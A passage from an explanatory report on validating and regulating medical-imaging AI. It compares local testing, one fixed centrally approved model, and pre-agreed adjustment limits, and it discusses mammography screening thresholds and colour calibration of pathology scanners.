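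The FDA publishes a summary or similar decision document for the devices it clears, but the detail varies. Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 AI devices in 2021 and found no public report of testing at more than one site for 93 of them. Only 17 had published evidence that the developers considered performance in demographic groups. The EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of device, which leaves out most imaging software. From 2028, the EU will require the instructions for high-risk AI systems to cover performance for specific groups of people, where appropriate.

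Even a list of the machines used in testing can be misleading. Kheiron had tested Mia on Hologic equipment, but not on the Hologic model used in Grampian. A hospital should therefore ask exactly which models and software versions were tested, and how many ill patients were scanned on each.

### Local tests, one fixed model or agreed limits

One view is that every hospital should validate a model on its own patients, and again after each change. The Grampian and London results support this, because in both places the AUC was high but the first threshold was wrong. The objection is that a hospital would need about 9,600 screening examinations to find the 86 cancers required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and it may have a new software version by then. The Grampian team doubted that many centres had the data or expertise to adjust thresholds, and proposed a national framework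 with representative datasets.

That proposal points towards central approval of one fixed model for every hospital to use unchanged. A central body has the resources to run tests as large as the Norwegian comparison, although the images in that comparison all came from one model of machine. Britain could also re-test each new version on the image sets already used to check human readers, as *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes. However, those sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, so they can't be used to predict how many women a given clinic will recall.

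A fixed model works better if its input images are standardised first. Pathology laboratories can do this with a calibration slide of known colours. In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025) consider fine-tuning at each site impractical and problematic under device rules, and test such a slide instead. They scanned it on four machines, corrected the images, and trained prostate cancer models on the corrected images from one machine. Agreement with pathologists on cancer grade, measured by weighted kappa, rose at all three outside hospitals. At Stavanger, for example, it rose from 0.547 to 0.670 for a model built on UNI. At Karolinska, calibration raised an older type of model's agreement on grade from 0.354 to 0.738 but lowered its specificity for detecting cancer from 98.7% to 81.3%.

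The third position allows continuous adjustment within limits that a regulator has agreed in advance. It suits thresholds best, because resetting one needs no labels and staff can reverse the change at once. Updates to the network's weights are much harder to keep within limits, since an update can improve average performance and still miss cancers that the previous version found, as the Norwegian comparison showed. Even a threshold needs a limit on how far it may move automatically, in case the model is flagging more patients because more of them are ill.
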